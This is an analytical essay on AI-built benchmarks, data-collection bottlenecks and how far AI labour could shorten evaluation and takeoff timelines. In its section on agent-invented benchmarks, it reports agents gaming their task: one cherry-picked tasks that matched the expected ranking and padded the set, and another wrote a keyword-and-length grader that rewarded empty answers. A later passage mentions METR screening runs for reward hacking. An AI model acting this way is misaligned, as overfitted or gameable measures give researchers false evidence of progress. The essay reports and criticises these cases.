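All the broken versions of the grader failed the builder's checks, but so did the real one. Only three of the five pairs had a five-point gap, because very few of the 52 tasks separated the models. Before rescoring, the researchers had set a looser rule for this small sample, and under that rule the real grader passed while the broken ones failed.

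The grader that did not read the code still ranked all five pairs correctly, presumably because better models also write more convincing reports. It failed the checks only because it approved almost everything, and it would have met them with a pass threshold of exactly 94. A correct ranking is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark measures the intended skill.

The real grader responded to the code itself. On 142 tasks, it always passed the programmers' solution and never passed a solution to a different task. When given only the first half of the changed files, it passed them between 8% and 28% of the time.

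Its scores were less stable than its rankings. On related benchmarks that the same system built, up to one verdict in six changed when the researchers repeated a run without changes. As graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ranked the agents in the same order, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave scores about 11.5 points higher. A laboratory that switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 halfway through a project could mistake the higher scores for progress.

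Comparing work with a merged solution can also be too narrow a test of quality. On the related benchmarks, models that reasoned for longer more often made changes beyond those in the reference solution, and they lost marks on a check of the work's scope. That penalty is fair if the extra changes were unnecessary, but not if they improved the software.

### Tasks that agents invent

Tasks drawn from merged code can cover only work that somebody has already done. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents to invent the tasks. Each agent had to build a cheap substitute for one of two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks).

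Each agent received the scores of seven models on the original benchmark, with records of their attempts. It then had up to 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a program to grade them, and could test its drafts on the seven models. Most agents finished early, some in about five hours. The researchers then collected new answers from the seven models and from three others that the agents could not test.

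They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of models that the substitute ranks in the same order as the original does. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Agent | Terminal-Bench, all pairs | Terminal-Bench, pairs with an unseen model | SWE-bench Verified, all pairs | SWE-bench Verified, pairs with an unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 41.7% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
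| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 31.8% |

The best results were 68.9% on Terminal-Bench and 61.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and the average over all ten runs was 53%. Even the best results may be due to chance, because with ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and the highest was 0.59.

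DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified ordered 70% of pairs correctly among the seven models the agent could test, but only 14% of pairs that included a new model. A benchmark can score this far below chance by misplacing just a few models. If it puts three strong models near the bottom, nearly every pair that includes one of them will be in the wrong order.

The agents' records show how they overfitted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched a larger pool for nine tasks on which the models' scores happened to match the expected order, then padded the set with tasks on which every model scored the same. The resulting set had 90% accuracy on the saved answers but only 55% on fresh answers from the same seven models. GPT-5.4 wrote a grader based on keywords and length, which gave high scores to answers made up of keywords, padding and a function that did nothing.

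Opus 4.7 wrote its test more carefully. It found that all seven models got full marks on 42 of its first 50 tasks, so it wrote harder ones. It also corrected mistakes in its reference answers. Over about ten hours, its accuracy on the seven models rose from 35% to 80%, but it fell to 50% on fresh answers from the same models.

All five agents are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the reported results include only one attempt per agent at each benchmark. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what the best agents could do in late 2026.

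Zhu and colleagues' experiment was also a harder test than Meta's. One substitute's scores were off by only three points on average, yet it ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so many of the models must have been nearly tied. Shahidi and colleagues put close models in the same tier and did not require the builder to order them. Zhu and colleagues' agents also had to replace long sessions of practical work with questions that a model could answer in text.

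The source of the tasks probably mattered most. Programmers had already decided what needed doing, done it and accepted the result, so Meta's builder did not have to invent problems or solutions, and every task came with something like a trusted label. An agent that invents tasks has to make these judgements itself.

### Why a known ranking is outside information

Both projects relied on knowing in advance which models were better. Shahidi and colleagues used release order and public results, while Zhu and colleagues used scores from existing benchmarks. Such a ranking is outside information, because somebody first has to test the models on tasks with trusted answers.

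An old ranking may also be wrong for a new skill. Suppose a laboratory wants a benchmark for research taste and assumes its newer models have better taste. If it keeps only benchmarks on which those models score higher, it can't discover that its latest training method made their taste worse.

Automated AI researchers could produce some rankings themselves. They could expect a model to score higher than a copy saved earlier in its training, or than the same model given less time to think. These expectations are reasonable but not certain. In Meta's tests, Opus 4.7's pass rate was 2.2 percentage points lower at extra-high effort than at high effort, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

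Plentiful labour weakens the ranking check because it allows more attempts. With four models in three tiers, a random order is acceptable one time in twelve. The five-point margin makes this much rarer. When Shahidi and colleagues shuffled the results so that no model was truly better, at most 0.22% of random sets of tasks passed. But at that rate, if AI researchers tried 500 worthless benchmarks, the chance of at least one passing would be about two in three. This is another case of Goodhart's law. Testing the survivors on fresh tasks and unseen models would remove most of them, but only if the builder couldn't keep adjusting its benchmarks to the new results.

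The supply of human solutions may shrink too. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code, by the company's own count. A benchmark based on recent changes at such a company would increasingly compare one model's code with another's. A high score might partly reflect habits that the models share, unless human review or later use had shown that the merged code was good.

### Whether harder tasks are better tasks

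Laboratories with very strong models need benchmarks that those models fail. In *AutoSciBench*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write tasks for such benchmarks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. The model drafts a question with data files and a reference answer, then attempts it three times. If any attempt succeeds, or if a judge finds the question has no clear answer, the model revises the task. It can produce up to ten versions of each task.

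In one task, a solver had to count the molecules in a sample using short DNA barcodes attached to them. The task was too easy at first because counting the different barcodes gave the right answer. The revised version included misread barcodes like those in real laboratory data. In all three attempts at this version, the solver counted the misread barcodes as extra molecules.

Kim and colleagues also had the model write notes on what made earlier tasks hard and use those notes to plan new tasks. In a comparison in materials science, this raised the share of hard tasks from 15% to 50%.

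Ten models averaged 79.8% on an existing human-made benchmark in computational biology and 57.4% on the tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote. In materials science, the averages were 95.7% and 70.2%. Tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol were easier, with averages of 74.1% in computational biology and 77.6% in materials science. Each question cost $22 to $114 to generate, far more than the toy burger shop but less than most commercial training tasks.

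A low score doesn't prove that the tasks are good. Kim and colleagues rated a task as hard if no valid attempt matched the reference answer, which can also happen when the reference answer is wrong. If 5% of draft tasks have wrong answers and 10% of the rest are too difficult for the model, then out of 100 drafts, five will look hard because the answer is wrong and about 9.5 because the problem is difficult. About a third of the "hard" tasks would therefore be faulty. A judge that caught four out of five wrong answers would reduce this to about a tenth. In *AutoSciBench*, however, the same model wrote and judged the tasks, so it could make the same mistakes in both roles.

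Later models' scores provide some reassurance about the reference answers. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, so no more than about 6% of the reference answers can be wrong, unless Astra makes the same mistakes as the older model. A larger share of the reference answers could be wrong in Opus 4.8's biology tasks, on which no model scored above 81%.

Tuning tasks against one model also makes comparisons unfair to that model. On tasks written by Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 77.5% and Opus 4.8 averaged 62.3%. On tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 averaged 82.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.9%. Each model scored lower than the other on the tasks it wrote, probably because the method favours tasks that the model writing them fails. A laboratory that used its latest model to write a benchmark could therefore underestimate that model.

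Kim and colleagues also had AI judges rate the tasks for quality. The generated tasks scored higher on average than the human-made ones in all three fields, but the judges were the two models that had written the generated tasks. Even these judges rated the human-made questions in materials science as easier to verify.

### Errors that people leave in benchmarks

Human-made benchmarks have similar faults. Reviewers had screened every task in SWE-bench Verified by hand to remove unreliable ones. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the tasks that OpenAI did not audit may also have faults.

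OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model's score could therefore reflect both correct repairs marked wrong and remembered solutions marked right.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that many errors come from the curse of knowledge. Someone who has written a solution tends to forget which of its choices the instructions leave out. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and its creators confirmed all of them. The creators and nine subject experts had previously reviewed the tasks over several rounds.

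In one task, the instructions named one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read another. A second task asked for a list of drugs written as chemical codes, but the grader searched for the drugs' ordinary names. A model that followed the instructions exactly would fail. The instructions, solution and grader can each look reasonable alone, so a reviewer has to compare them to notice the contradiction.

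When the benchmark's creators released a corrected version, the reported scores of several small models changed by at most two percentage points, some up and some down. Such faults matter more when two models have similar scores, or when a model has solved nearly all the other problems.

### AI auditors and their false alarms

Tu and colleagues found the defects with a system called BenchGuard. It gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and computing environment, and asks it to look for contradictions. The model has to cite the lines that support each finding so a person can check it quickly.

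An independent comparison used 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark. Experts had already reviewed these tasks and revised 17 of them, addressing 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 issues exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The whole audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

The 83.3% figure depends on what counts as a match. A model compared each finding with the experts' revisions, and the researchers checked by hand every match it labeled exact. Two other models made the same comparison and counted 19 and 17 exact matches.

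Nobody knows how many of BenchGuard's reports were false alarms. The five models made 383 reports, including duplicates, and 111 at least partly matched an expert's revision. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 themselves. They considered 24 to be strong evidence of a contradiction. These 24 described problems in five tasks, but Tu and colleagues do not treat even those problems as confirmed. The rest included complaints about grading with no demonstrated harm, disputes over defensible scientific choices and requests for unnecessary detail.

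In one of those five, the experts had missed that the reference solution left out two samples, even though the question was about all the significant genes in a study. The omission was undocumented, but all five models noticed it. The experts also made at least one unnecessary correction, adding a rule about number formats to a question whose grader already accepted both formats.

Sorting the unmatched reports took less than an hour, so false alarms take little time to handle if a competent person can dismiss them. They would be more dangerous if an AI builder acted on them automatically, because changing a correct grader in response to one would create a new error. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend that people approve repairs.

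BenchGuard could save most of the labour of comparing files. Laboratories could run it on every draft instead of waiting for users to find mistakes after release. But an audit for contradictions can't catch an error that a benchmark's instructions, solution and grader all share. It also can't show whether the tasks resemble the work the laboratory cares about. Programmers had partly settled that question for Meta's benchmarks by choosing to make the changes. For a skill that no person or model has yet shown, there are no accepted solutions or trusted ranking, so the builders may have to try the proposed answers in the real world to find out which ones work.

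## Data that must be observed

When the only way to check an answer is to try it in the real world, builders need observed data. AI labour could design the test and analyse the results within hours, but how long the test takes to run depends on what the builders are observing.

| Kind of observation | Example | What sets the pace | What more collectors add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | How firmly a robot must grip a wet plate | Instruments, and the process under study | More measurements at once, until the instruments run out |
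| Human behaviour and preference | Whether diners order a new dish | People making real choices | More choices per week |
| Delayed outcome | Whether a borrower repays within two years | The passage of time | More cases, but no earlier answer |
| Human performance | How long a programmer takes to repair a database | Skilled people | More tasks timed at once, but no shorter attempts |

### Throughput and delay

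Throughput is the number of observations a project makes in a given time, and hiring more collectors raises it. Delay is the time between an action and its result, which hiring doesn't change. If a project needs *N* observations and has *k* collectors who each make *r* of them per month, its calendar time in months is at least

*S* + *N*/(*kr*) + *L*,

where *S* is the set-up time and *L* is the delay before an outcome is known. Set-up includes recruiting people, getting permission and building instruments. Extra collectors shrink only the middle term, and they stop helping once each of them makes a single observation.

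Davidson's plan for teaching AI systems ordinary jobs relies on collecting a lot of data quickly. In his essay for Forethought, he suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would yield about 333 person-years of experience per job, which he rounds to 300, or roughly what eight people gain in forty-year careers.

Suppose the job is lending to small businesses, and nobody knows whether a loan was a good decision until two years later. Not counting set-up, the project takes 28 months.

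| People recording | Time to record 333 person-years | Time until the last outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 months | 28 months |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 24.4 months |
| 100,000 | Just over a day | 24 months |

Using a hundred times as many people shortens the project by only 14%. An AI system could still learn to imitate loan officers as soon as the recordings were ready, because imitation doesn't require knowing which loans went bad. It would need those outcomes to lend better than the officers do, so the delay matters mainly for surpassing ordinary human work.

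The delay repeats each time a team has to act on one set of results before collecting the next. If the lender changes its rules after seeing who repaid, and wants to test the new rules the same way, it has to wait another two years.

Better sample efficiency has the same effect on the formula as more collectors. With 1,000 people, a learner that needs a tenth of the data finishes in 12 days, but the loans still take two years. Efficiency matters most where there are few people to record. For skills specific to one role, Davidson expects an AI system to shadow the person who does that job, as an apprentice would, and he accepts that this would be slower. In that case *k* is 1, and more money can't raise it. A system that needs 1,000 hours of that person's work has to follow them for 25 weeks, and cutting the requirement to 100 hours shortens this to two and a half weeks.

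### Recording people at work

In his interview with Transformer, Reed expected that recording experts would take months even if every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and advised the AI when it had problems.

Slow results explain those months better than the volume of data does, since 50,000 employees would record 333 person-years in about two and a half days. Suppose an engineer changes the temperature of one step in chip production, and the affected chips reach final testing three months later. The camera captures the change at once, but nobody can label it a good or bad decision until the tests. If the team then finds that the recordings lack something important, such as the sensor readings that prompted the change, it has to record again and wait another three months, so four rounds take a year.

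Automated AI researchers could avoid some of the failed rounds by trying to predict each engineer's next action from the recording and asking the engineer about wrong predictions the same day. This would reveal missing sensor readings within a week, but not whether the engineer's habits were good.

Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs told Transformer that recordings of experts are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods, and that a company that tried to move too fast would "just produce slop". Davidson expects learning methods produced by a software explosion to handle messy data, as people do. But if companies need the recordings to automate AI research in the first place, they can't wait for those methods.

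### Robot demonstrations

Robotics already depends on recordings of people, so it gives some idea of how collection works in practice. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer stores the commands and camera images. *λ₀* (2026) notes that this depends on having enough robots and on repeatedly resetting the scene.

Putting objects back between robot demonstrations can take longer than the demonstrations themselves. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robots with two arms, includes 1,800 real demonstrations of 18 tasks, which total 17.91 hours, or about 36 seconds each. If each reset took a minute, resetting would add 30 hours. Someone then inspected every recording by hand.

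Even so, the datasets have become large. *Being-H0.5* (2026) pooled about 14,000 hours of robot data from 30 types of robot. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes models trained on up to 30,000 hours and tested on tasks unlike those in training.

| Hours of training data | Success rate on one robot's test suite |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

The last sixfold increase in data helped more than the seventeenfold increase before it, so the gains showed no sign of levelling off. But the comparison did not hold computing power constant, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain.

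If 1,000 operators each recorded four usable hours a day, they would produce 30,000 hours in about eight days. But they would need 1,000 robots, and a company that doesn't have them would first have to buy or build them, which would take much longer than the recording.

Cameras are easier to obtain than robots. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. The models' error in predicting human actions fell by about the same amount with each doubling of the video, and models with lower error performed better on a real robot. A thousand people could record 20,000 hours in half a working week. Three more doublings would take them about a month. This is good evidence for Davidson's claim that everyday recordings can be useful and quick to collect, at least for tasks that last seconds or minutes and visibly succeed or fail.

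Some robot data can only be collected after a model has been trained. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) found that success rose with more demonstrations and also with corrections that people made while the trained robot was working. These corrections respond to the robot's own mistakes, so they come in rounds, with more training in between.

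Data from one robot may also reduce how much another needs. The largest model in *GE-Act 2.0* was tested on a robot with little data of its own. It succeeded at flipping objects 20% of the time with only 1.2 hours of that robot doing the task in its training data, and at passing objects 34% of the time with 3.9 hours. These rates are much too low for a working robot, but an hour of demonstrations would have been of very little use without the other data.

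### Cars, proteins and automated laboratories

Failed attempts at flipping an object have minor consequences, but failed attempts at driving can kill people. Transformer describes a case study in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical limits slow each round of learning.

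Even after a self-driving car has learned to drive, proving that it is safe takes a great deal more driving. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving system would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before its developer could be 95% confident that its rate was no worse. A thousand cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take three years. Ten thousand cars would take less than four months, but that would put ten times as many unproven cars on the road. If a software update changes how the cars drive, some of the earlier miles no longer count as evidence of safety.

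Driving is a poor guide to jobs where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. An AI system that fills in a spreadsheet badly can try again at once. Driving is a much better guide to surgery or running a power grid.

Protein structures are a more hopeful case. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, opened in 1971 with seven entries. Laboratories around the world added to it in parallel for almost fifty years, and it held about 170,000 structures when Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on them in 2020. AlphaFold 2 was also trained on its own confident predictions for proteins that nobody had measured. It could then predict most structures far faster than anyone could measure them.

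The model replaced many later measurements, but not the ones it was trained on. Its developers also needed new observations to test it. They entered a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. A few dozen new structures were enough for a convincing test, compared with 170,000 for training.

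Automated laboratories use robots to make physical measurements faster. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which its builders described in *Nature* in 2023, ran day and night for 17 days and tried to make almost 60 inorganic compounds. The powders still had to spend hours in a furnace, and the software could propose a revised recipe only after the previous one had failed.

Outside chemists later disputed many of the A-Lab's reported successes, largely because of how its software had interpreted the X-ray measurements. Faster instruments don't help much if the labels are wrong. AI labour could check such interpretations more carefully, but settling some disputes would require another measurement.

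### Timing people

Measuring human performance takes skilled people's time, and faster instruments don't shorten it. METR rates the difficulty of its tasks by how long they take a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

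When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14, and relied on estimates for the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much this uncertainty matters. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the models' horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data is therefore a much better measure of how quickly models improve than of how long a task they can do today. However, stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks,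 which might bias the trend too, and the analysis couldn't test for this.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the earlier trend as a doubling every four months. At that rate, a horizon starting at 16 hours, the point beyond which METR called its old measurements unreliable, would reach 128 hours after a year and about 1,000 after two. Someone working forty hours a week would take 25 weeks to make one attempt at a 1,000-hour task, and the horizon would almost triple while the builders waited.

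*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer measurements. They include tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old set, according to Newsroom America. Some tasks also need people to judge the result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

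Running a model on the tasks is quicker to automate. METR says the roughly 1,000 attempts should take about a day, but a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because people have to fix broken tasks, restart failed runs and look for reward hacking. Most of this work is thinking, so AI labour could remove much of the delay.

### A trial with 153 novices

Developers sometimes need to know what people can do with a model's help, which is slower to measure than what the model can do alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half also had access to leading language models. Participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.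 The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models had beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, so developers who relied on those tests might have expected a bigger benefit. The numbers are too small to rule out such a benefit. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI help also got further through most tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

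A larger trial would give a clearer answer, and it would take no longer if there were enough laboratories for everyone to work during the same eight weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part. The eight weeks are harder to shorten, because cells take days to grow and beginners need time to fail and try again.

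Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Faster AI labour might have reduced the analysis and writing to days. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results may not hold for newer generations. If a company trained a new generation every two weeks, four would appear during a single trial.

### What can replace observation

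Simulation works best for physical processes that follow known laws. *RoboCasa365* (2026) collected 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 simulated household tasks. For 60 basic tasks, software then expanded each set of 100 demonstrations to 10,000 by adapting the originals to new arrangements of objects. *AXIS* (2026) lets people steer simulated robots through a web browser, so collectors don't need a robot.

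A simulator also tracks every object's position, so it can label success automatically. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, software ended each simulated attempt once the task was complete, while a human operator had to decide when to end attempts on the real robot. The project collected 51.5 hours of teleoperation in simulation and about 9 hours on the physical robot.

Too much simulated data can teach a robot the simulator's mistakes. *Being-H0.5* limited simulated data to 26% of the training mix for this reason. Developers therefore still need to test on real machines, but tests of short tasks are fast. Measuring a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 attempts, which one robot could finish in 13 hours at two minutes each.

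Simulated people are less useful because they can't reproduce choices that real customers haven't made yet. They can show whether an AI shop manager handles a refund correctly, but the builders still have to observe whether real customers come back.

When nobody can write down the laws that govern a system, developers can train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. Davidson mentions EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games from little play by planning inside its own model of the game. World models work best for short tasks in situations similar to those in the recordings they were trained on. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only 37% of hundred-step sequences contain no error. A robot trained inside the model may also find actions that work only because the model is wrong about them, so developers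 need to test the robot's chosen actions on real equipment, especially those that are rare in the recordings.

More sample-efficient learning helps most with behaviour that people can demonstrate, such as office work. It reduces the data needed for learning but not the data needed for testing. Measuring the success rate of a system that learned a task from ten examples would take the same 385 attempts as measuring that of a system that learned from a million.

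Unused records are the best substitute for waiting for delayed outcomes, because their outcomes are already known. A bank with ten years of loan files can train a model today on decisions whose results it knows. Hospitals, factories and insurers have similar archives, though they may not agree to share them. But records cover only the choices that people made. The bank doesn't know whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and finding out would require a trial with new loans and another two-year wait.

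The longest waits are in medicine. Transformer notes that even an advanced AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Researchers could answer part of that question now using records of people who have taken an existing drug for decades, but no such records exist for a drug invented this year. Instead of waiting, researchers can use an early sign, such as a change in the blood after three months, if earlier trials have shown that it predicts the later outcome. But a drug that works in a new way might change the sign without slowing ageing, and researchers would have to follow the patients to find out.

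## How much construction time would shrink

A trial that follows patients for decades barely speeds up if AI designs it in a minute, whereas a benchmark whose tasks take months to write could be ready much sooner. Amdahl's law gives a way to calculate the difference. If a project's stages follow one another, its overall speed-up is

*S* = 1/Σ(*f*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is stage *i*'s share of the original calendar time and *s*ᵢ is how many times faster that stage becomes. A stage that AI can't speed up has an *s* of 1. If such stages took a fifth of the original time, the project can never become more than five times as fast.

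### A forty-week benchmark

Suppose a team needs 40 weeks to build a benchmark: 4 for design, 16 for writing tasks and graders, 8 for review, 8 for human baselines and 4 for model runs. If AI labour made the first three stages 50 times as fast, their 28 weeks would shrink to about four days. The human baselines and model runs would still take 12 weeks, so the whole project would take about 12.6 weeks, a 3.2-fold speed-up.

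Even faster AI would save almost no more time, because a team that designed, wrote and reviewed the tasks instantly would still need 12 weeks. Recruiting four times as many volunteers would help far more. If the extra volunteers cut the baselines to 2 weeks, the project would take about 6.6 weeks, a 6.1-fold speed-up.

The formula assumes that no two stages overlap. When some do, the calendar time is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it. Overlap between stages that stay slow raises the gain. For example, volunteers and models can attempt the tasks during the same weeks, since neither needs the other's results. Overlap between the stages that AI speeds up lowers the gain, because the human team was already saving some of that time.

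A failed check can force another round. Suppose the model runs show that models can exploit the graders. The team then has to repair the tasks and repeat the baselines and model runs. AI labour would cut the repair time from four weeks to less than a day, but the extra round would still add about six weeks.

| Assumptions | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three stages 5 times as fast | 40 | 17.6 | 2.3 |
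| First three stages 50 times as fast | 40 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| The same, but reviewers always worked alongside the writers | 32 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 50 times as fast, and baselines cut to 2 weeks | 40 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| The same, with baselines and model runs at the same time | 36 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 50 times as fast, baselines cut to 2 weeks, one extra round for both teams | 56 | 12.6 | 4.4 |
| The same, but two extra rounds for the AI team only | 40 | 18.7 | 2.1 |
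| The same, but one extra round for the human team only | 56 | 6.6 | 8.5 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of four, although the AI writes tasks equally fast in both. Finding a bad grader before the volunteers start therefore saves much more time than writing tasks faster.

### A corpus and a set of loans

Building a rephrased corpus requires chips but no volunteers. Suppose it takes 8 weeks to write instructions, code the pipeline and read output, plus 4 weeks of computation. If the first 8 weeks of work were done 50 times as fast, the project would take 4.2 weeks instead of 12, a 2.9-fold speed-up. With twice as many chips, it might take 2.2 weeks.

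The computation could also take less time during a takeoff. Forethought's earlier report suggests that more efficient algorithms would progressively speed up experiments and training runs on the same chips. A company would get this speedup only if it didn't use the efficiency gains for larger models.

Building a dataset of two-year loan outcomes would barely speed up. Suppose it takes 36 months, with 5 months spent on design and analysis, 3 getting permission, 4 recording loan officers at work and 24 waiting to see who repays. Making the design and analysis 50 times as fast would cut the total to 31.1 months, a 1.2-fold speed-up.

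### Competition for chips

Researchers need the same chips to run experiments and to generate data. Transformer reports guesses that data generation takes around 20% of AI companies' computing power. If other projects took half the chips used for the rephrased corpus, its computation would take 8 weeks instead of 4, and the speed-up would fall to 1.5-fold.

The conflict would get worse if data had to be better than human experts' work, because models would have to run longer on each item. Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips to generate data and 80,000 for experiments, and each item now needs four times as much computation. Making the same amount of data would take 80,000 chips and leave 20,000 for experiments. Under the square-root rule that Cotra uses, this would halve the rate at which researchers find better algorithms, and they would need four times as much labour to make up for it.

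The company could instead keep the old division of computing power and make a quarter as much data. It would have to run more experiments to find out which choice is better. The AI researchers also run on chips, so adding more researchers takes computing power from both uses.

Ordinary rephrasing, which needs only a small generator, would cause less conflict than training environments for AI research.

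### Coordinating many copies

The 50-fold speed-up in these examples assumes that many copies of an AI can share the work efficiently. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that a project can use only a limited number of researchers at once. He calls the means of dividing work and recombining the results "parallelization technology". In his model, the effective research input is the supply of researchers or the number that this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. If a project can use only 1,000 copies, a company with a million copies gets no more done on it than a company with 1,000.

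Some of the limit comes from experiments, whose steps have to follow one another. The rest comes from coordination. Suppose each copy spends a thousandth of its time keeping up with each of the others. Then *n* copies do about as much work as

*n*(1 − *n*/1,000)

copies that never need to communicate. Output peaks at 500 copies, which do the work of 250, and 1,000 copies get nothing done. A sensible manager would divide them into small teams, but somebody then has to combine the teams' work.

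Copies of an AI researcher should be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without any training. He expects a large but limited one-time gain from this.

The same similarity can make copies repeat each other's ideas. Suppose they choose benchmark tasks at random from 2,000 ideas that occur to all of them. 500 drafts would contain about 440 different tasks, while 10,000 drafts would contain about 1,990. Twenty times as many drafts would produce only four and a half times as many different tasks. Assigning each copy its own topic would reduce the repetition, but wouldn't add ideas that none of them would have. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied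 than human ones.

For a whole takeoff, the result depends on how quickly coordination improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than AI technology in general, Trammell's model still produces an explosion, only later. If it improves more slowly than AI technology in general, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast coordination improves.

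### What slower data does to a takeoff

Even if a benchmark takes much less time to build, it can be further behind the models when it is finished if model development speeds up more than construction does. In the forty-week example, a company that trains a new generation every six months trains about one and a half generations while people build the benchmark. If AI labour cuts construction to 6.6 weeks but the company trains a new generation every two weeks, it trains more than three in that time.

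The company could start another benchmark every two weeks, so a new one was always nearly ready. This would keep the volunteers permanently busy, and each benchmark would still be designed for models three generations old. Or it could skip the human baseline and finish each benchmark in 4.6 weeks, but it would no longer know how its models compared with people.

Slow dataset construction doesn't necessarily slow the rest of AI research by the same factor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under Amdahl's law, this would be consistent with the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported if that speed-up applied to about 52% of the original work. The comparison is rough because the staff were describing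 the newest model, while the benchmark trend covers a whole year.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR looked at data.

If AI labour made research on algorithms ten times as fast but work on data only twice as fast, the effect of the slower data work on a takeoff would also depend on how much progress comes from data.

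| Share of software progress from better data | Speed-up if data and algorithms contribute independently | Speed-up if every advance needs both, one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Two-thirds | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The middle column is an ordinary weighted average, and the last column uses Amdahl's law.

### How much past progress came from data

Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" for all the improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that much of it comes from better data, and cites the large sums that laboratories pay experts to write questions and answers. He admits he offers no detailed evidence. To test this, he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation.

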